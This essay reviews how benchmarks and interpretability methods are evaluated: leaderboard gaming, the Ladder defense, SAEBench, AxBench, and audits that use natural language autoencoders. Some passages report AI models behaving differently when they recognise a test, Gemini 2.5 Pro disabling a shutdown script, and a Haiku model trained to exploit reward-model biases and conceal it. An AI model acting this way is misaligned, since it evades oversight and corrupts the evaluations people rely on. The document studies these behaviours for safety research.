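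Publishing only the best score from several versions raises the published score even when every version is equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. On the usual scale, a 17-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of votes, and the margins of error were around 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 versions added about 50 points.

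Companies also received prompts and votes from the site, which they could use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test with similar prompts. The benefit for other tasks was limited. This is the study's most direct evidence that a model can get better at a leaderboard without getting much better in general. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the site, and they disclose this connection.

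Small leads can be uninformative even when nobody hides model versions. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be statistically significant, even before allowing for hidden versions. One of the three remaining leads stayed significant after allowing for two hidden versions, but not three.

### How contests protect their tests

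The simplest protection is to hide the answers, but each score the organizers report still reveals something about them. The private part of Kaggle's test set works because competitors get no scores on it until the contest ends. MIB's private test set gives weaker protection because, although its items are secret, BlackboxNLP's competitors could see scores on it twice a week. It therefore served the same purpose as the public part of Kaggle's test set, and no further set was held back for the final ranking.

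In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack that uses only the reported scores and assumes that every hidden answer is 0 or 1.

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%, which by luck agree slightly more often than not with the hidden answers.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of these lists give.

With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 random lists, the final entry should score about 57%, although its real accuracy is 50%. The inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Contest organizers usually slow the attack by limiting how often teams may submit and by rounding scores.

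Blum and Hardt's own defense, the Ladder, withholds scores that carry little information. The organizers choose a step size, such as one percentage point, and treat each submission as follows:

1. Measure the entry's error rate on the hidden data.
2. If the error is lower than the team's best displayed error by more than the step, display the new error, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, display the old one again.

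Suppose a team's first entry has an error of 20.4%, which the leaderboard displays as 20%. The second has an error of 19.6%, which is better but not below the 19% needed to change the display, so the team still sees 20%. A third entry has an error of 18.7%, and the display changes to 19%. Because the team never sees small fluctuations, it can't exploit them.

Blum and Hardt proved that the largest error on such a leaderboard grows at most in proportion to

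(log k / n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test items. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles log k, which raises this bound by 26%. Under the attack on an ordinary leaderboard, the same increase multiplies the inflation by about ten, until it nears its ceiling.

They also devised a version that sets its own step, using the usual random variation in the difference between two entries. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest with 200 teams, only a few of the top ten entries changed places. But the guarantee assumes each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

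It is unclear how often contests need this protection. Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting on Kaggle that they question whether limits on reuse make results more reliable. Kaggle already limited submissions, though, so its record doesn't show what would happen without limits. On a 50-question test, the Ladder would prevent some false precision, but the organizers would need more questions to detect small improvements.

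New data offers stronger protection because competitors can't have tuned their entries to it. MUC, TREC and CASP all used new test material, and CASP's wasn't public when teams submitted. New material isn't always enough, however. Chatbot Arena gets new prompts every day, but Singh and colleagues found that many were exact or near copies of prompts from earlier months.

Disclosure rules address selective reporting. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping all scores public once a model has been submitted and publishing a limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Organizers can also announce a test's retirement date in advance. MUC's name-finding task and GLUE both stopped being informative within a few years, and a retirement date would discourage people from quoting scores long after that.

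### The particular risks for interpretability

Interpretability contests have had very few participants. Sixteen groups took part in MUC's 1995 evaluation and eighteen teams in the 2019 meaning task, compared with four overlapping teams in BlackboxNLP's shared task. With so few entries, participants are unlikely to overfit the test set soon. The greater risk is mistaking a team's skill or computing budget for the merits of its method, since hardly any method has been entered by two independent teams.

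A small field also makes it hard to keep organizers and competitors apart. The organizers of the 2019 meaning task left five of the eighteen teams out of the official ranking because they had submitted late, used extra training data or included a co-organizer. Arad and colleagues listed the entry from the team with two organizers in the same tables as the others. Nothing suggests that this team had an unfair advantage, but a separate listing would remove any doubt with no drawback. The 1995 MUC evaluation began with a full rehearsal whose results the organizers reported anonymously, which was a useful way to attract cautious entrants.

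The most serious risk is that many interpretability methods train on something close to the evaluation metric. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains its rotation on the same agreement that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures, and Mondorf and colleagues tuned edge pruning on MIB's two circuit scores.

Training on a metric is normal in machine learning, and it is harmless when the metric is the goal, as with an image classifier that only needs to label new photographs correctly. But a high IIA is only evidence for an explanation, and training can produce a high score even when the network lacks the proposed mechanism. Private test items catch some of these cases. For example, testing on new names exposed the problem with Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps on untrained networks. Private items can miss other cases, because a wrong algorithm may also pass on unseen inputs that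 resemble the training data.

In such cases, the organizers would have to hide more than the test items. MUC's organizers withheld the subject of the 1995 task until four weeks before the test, so teams couldn't spend months fitting their programs to it. Interpretability organizers could similarly announce the metric and the general kind of intervention but reveal the exact interventions only after teams have submitted their explanations. A circuit fitted to one kind of ablation would then be tested with another. If Miller and colleagues are right that each ablation sets a different task, some circuits that weren't fitted to one ablation would fail too, so entrants would need to say beforehand which interventions their explanation covers.

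## Should explanations be compared by how useful they are?

Developers can train an explanation to score well on a faithfulness test even if it is false. Some researchers therefore propose giving every method the same practical task, such as uncovering a model's hidden goal, and scoring only the result. This lets them compare explanations made of different units, such as neurons, sparse autoencoder features or paragraphs of prose. They can also include methods that ignore the model's internals, such as asking the model a question.

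### Practical tests for sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild activations and how few features they use. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether improvements on these measures carry over to anything else. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on two language models and scored them with eight metrics.

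Some metrics resemble practical tasks. In the spurious correlation removal test, a classifier learns to recognize professions from biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, so it partly learns gender instead. Researchers then set a few features associated with gender to zero and measure how much of the bias disappears. In another test, they suppress features that respond to biology texts and check whether the model gets biology questions wrong while keeping its other knowledge.

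Better reconstruction didn't reliably make autoencoders more useful. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, rebuilt activations somewhat less accurately than the best designs but came first on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction generally improved, but most designs got worse at separating concepts. They also report that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of the tasks.

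Chanin (2026), one of SAEBench's developers, later audited six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that some are unreliable. The two that did worst both involve removing features. One is spurious correlation removal. The other checks whether zeroing the features for one class, such as a profession, damages the classifier for that class without damaging the others. When the tests zeroed 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, so a barely trained autoencoder scored better than a finished one.

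Chance also had a large effect on the results. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and the spurious correlation removal metric, using ten features, ranked a different variant first each time. The most reliable metric trains classifiers on a handful of features and uses 113 datasets, up from five in an older version. Even with that metric, it was hard to tell similar autoencoders apart.

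Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to construct a perfect autoencoder containing the 4,096 most common ones. On spurious correlation removal with ten features, this perfect autoencoder ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features, autoencoders that matched the true features better tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.64).

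Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using the test, which clearly fails as a measure of truth. But someone who only wants a less biased classifier could read the result differently, since some features that misdescribed the activations did this job better than the true ones. The evidence is limited, because each run of the artificial test used only about a dozen pairs of concepts, but it is a direct example of false explanations being more useful than true ones.

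### AxBench and the simple baselines

SAEBench mostly compares sparse autoencoders with one another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders with other kinds of methods on two tasks, detecting whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and steering a model to include the concept in its answers. It uses 500 concepts, taken from published descriptions of autoencoder features, and two layers in each of two Gemma models.

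For each concept, a language model wrote training examples, and methods that learn from labeled data had 144 to work with. The detection test includes deliberately hard cases, in which a related word appears in another sense. For steering, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three qualities, and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

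An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" gets no credit.

The simplest method that uses activations is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts that contain it. The result is a direction, which researchers can use to detect the concept or add to the model's activations to steer the model. LoRA steers by training a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. A bag-of-words classifier counts the words in the text and doesn't use the model. The table gives averages over the four layers.

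| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labeled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |

Sparse autoencoders did badly in this comparison, and they rarely beat raw neurons in MIB either. However, their poor detection result is mostly due to the features' descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labeled data to choose a feature from the same autoencoder, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoder usually had a good feature for the concept, but the published description led to a different one. Choosing features with labeled data did not improve steering.

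A method's success at detection was a poor guide to its success at steering. Linear probes were nearly the best at detection but among the worst at steering. Simply counting words gives a detection score of 0.914, so a method can do well at detection without revealing anything about the network.

Better descriptions can help with steering too. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled features by comparing them with the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

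This is only a partial rebuttal, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge. They kept the concepts that the autoencoder already represented well, while the LoRA score comes from the original 500 concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, so these may have been easier. The study shows that autoencoders contain some good features for steering, but not that they could match LoRA on a concept someone else picks. It also suggests that AxBench partly measured label quality.

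### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later concluded that it had measured progress in the wrong way. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explained that new designs had lowered reconstruction error, but nobody knew what a given error meant for people using the autoencoder. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, which proved mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. Chanin cites a separate study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which such classifiers did worse than plain logistic regression when data was scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data.

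The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, though it still considers them powerful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. More broadly, it stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a task on today's models as a proxy for a goal for future ones, try the simplest methods first, and develop complicated methods only if the simple ones fail.

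One of the team's main examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

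*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives another example, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the team stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team explained the behavior and confirmed the explanation without examining the model's activations.

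The strongest argument for comparing methods by usefulness is that a practical task can show whether examining activations adds anything to reading the transcript. MIB and most other interpretability benchmarks compare internal methods only with other internal methods, so the winner could still be worse than reading the transcript.

### Auditing a deliberately altered model

In an auditing test, researchers alter a model and investigators have to find out what is wrong with it. The task is close to what a company does before releasing a model, except that the researchers know what goal they trained into the test model. They don't know which circuits carry out that goal, so the test can't check a proposed mechanism as InterpBench can.

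A well-known target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues altered in two stages. They first trained it on fake documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study lists 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, investigators must discover that the model has learned about the biases and is exploiting them, rather than just list its odd habits.

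Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used this model to test a new method. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of a language model. The first, called the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short passages of text. The second, called the reconstructor, gets only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that allows an accurate reconstruction. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

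FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

An FVE of 0.7 means the text removes 70% of the squared error. The Anthropic team's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The reward doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish that still allowed good reconstruction. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on readable summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be processing as it read a passage, rather than to summarize the passage literally.

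The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always talk to the altered model and, depending on the condition, also had an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search tool for the training data. Another Claude model graded the reports with a rubric that two researchers had adjusted until it agreed with their own grading of 22 reports.

In the hardest condition, the investigator had no access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the investigator found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. NLAs also helped when the investigator could search all of the training data. They didn't help when it could search only the data from the first stage, because a simple search there quickly found the fake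 study. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the investigator found.

Most audits with an NLA still failed, and the strength of the evidence for a difference between the tools depends on the number of runs. If the tools were equally good, a gap as large as 13 successes in 100 runs versus 3 in 100 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. For 4 successes in 30 runs versus 1 in 30, the probability would be about 35%.

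The comparison with sparse autoencoders was also uneven. Both tools were trained on general text without the fake documents, but the NLA's two models started as copies of the altered model, which had already been trained on them. The sparse autoencoder didn't have this advantage. A company auditing its own model could give an NLA the same advantage, so the comparison is a fair test of a practical tool, though a less fair test of which method reads activations better.

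The researchers also used a layer where an earlier study had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. An investigator with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use, so the success rate in a real audit might be lower.

### Useful explanations that are partly false

NLAs also show that an explanation can help without being accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations often contained false claims about the text, and that these didn't become rarer with training. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a rabbit, the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several tokens was more likely to be true.

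Even so, the explanations led to discoveries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Those examples are the evidence for the discovery, so it holds even if much of the NLA text was wrong.

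An audit can't show where the verbalizer gets its information, because the verbalizer is a full language model that can make its own inferences. When it mentions the Oxford study, the information might come from the activation or from what the verbalizer itself learned from the fake documents. Either source can help an investigator, but only the first supports a claim about what the model was computing at that token. Researchers could test this by giving the investigator NLA explanations of activations from unrelated prompts. If the investigator won just as often, the original explanations would tell us little about the particular activations they came from.

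Interventions provide better evidence about mechanism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's explanation at the end of the couplet's first line, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt activations from the original and edited explanations and added the difference to the model's activation at that point. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half of the attempts produced the intended change. Jacopin, who studied much smaller models, found no plan for the rhyme at the line break.

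The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the push might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus usually gave an even number even though the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't name any number.

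Some explanations make claims that no one can check directly. For example, NLA explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The researchers therefore checked whether this rate changed when it should, much as Cronbach and Meehl recommend for psychological tests. The rate was lower in real conversations than in most tests, and it generally fell when they made the test prompts more realistic. But in one test involving blackmail, the model openly said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the explanations flagged. The rate seems to track suspicion roughly, without giving its true frequency.

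*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that NLAs fail both as explanations and as tools, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the text and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts that people want to monitor. The point about tracing is correct and important. But the audit and the translated prompts are evidence that NLAs can be useful, and the editing experiments connect at least some of the text to the model's behavior.

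### True explanations that have no use yet

A true explanation can also score zero because nobody has found a use for it. Knowing how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" over "John" doesn't help anyone with a practical job, but researchers have used the circuit that makes this choice to learn how circuits can mislead them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Researchers found them in transformers, and the discovery later led to better state space models, which are a different type of network. A test of practical usefulness at the time of the discovery would have missed this later use.

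A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the same point about science in general, asking how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that methods aimed at understanding are at a disadvantage against simpler methods because they have extra overhead. As a result, the methods that survive are those that happened to win on the metric, whether or not they produced any understanding.

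Members of the DeepMind team disagree about how much curiosity-driven research the field needs, but they agree that some researchers should do it. They also argue that too many researchers already prefer such work, and that a few weeks of exploration should normally end in an objective test. The test can be of any prediction that could turn out to be false, and doesn't have to be a commercial or safety task.

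Predictions of this kind reduce the conflict between usefulness and truth. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. The result is useful to someone testing the model's safeguards, and if the model still refused, that would count against the explanation. A successful steering prompt doesn't provide a comparable test, because using it involves no claim about the model's internals.

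### The investigator's part in the score

A score on a practical task depends on both the tool and its user. In the audits of the altered Haiku model, the investigator did better when it could search only the first-stage training data than when it could search all the training data, although both included the fake study. With all the data, it assumed the problem came from the later stages and searched mostly there. This habit made its results worse, and another investigator might not have had it.

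Comparisons between tools are fair only if the investigator is the same, and even then the ranking may not hold for someone else. An expert might uncover the model's goal through conversation alone, which would make every tool appear equally good, while a beginner might fail with all of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their results aren't directly comparable with those of an earlier audit of the same model, because the two used different investigators.

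Usefulness is harder to fake than faithfulness in one way, because developers can't improve an audit score by choosing a favorable ablation. The investigator has to find a fact that someone else put in the model. But developers can still fit a tool to the task. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could get an excellent score on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people strategically.

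Auditing tests also become less useful over time. The Anthropic team chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its investigator partly because that model had no knowledge of the paper describing the altered Haiku model. An investigator with that knowledge could name the hidden goal without using any tool, so future audits will need new altered models whose goals remain secret.
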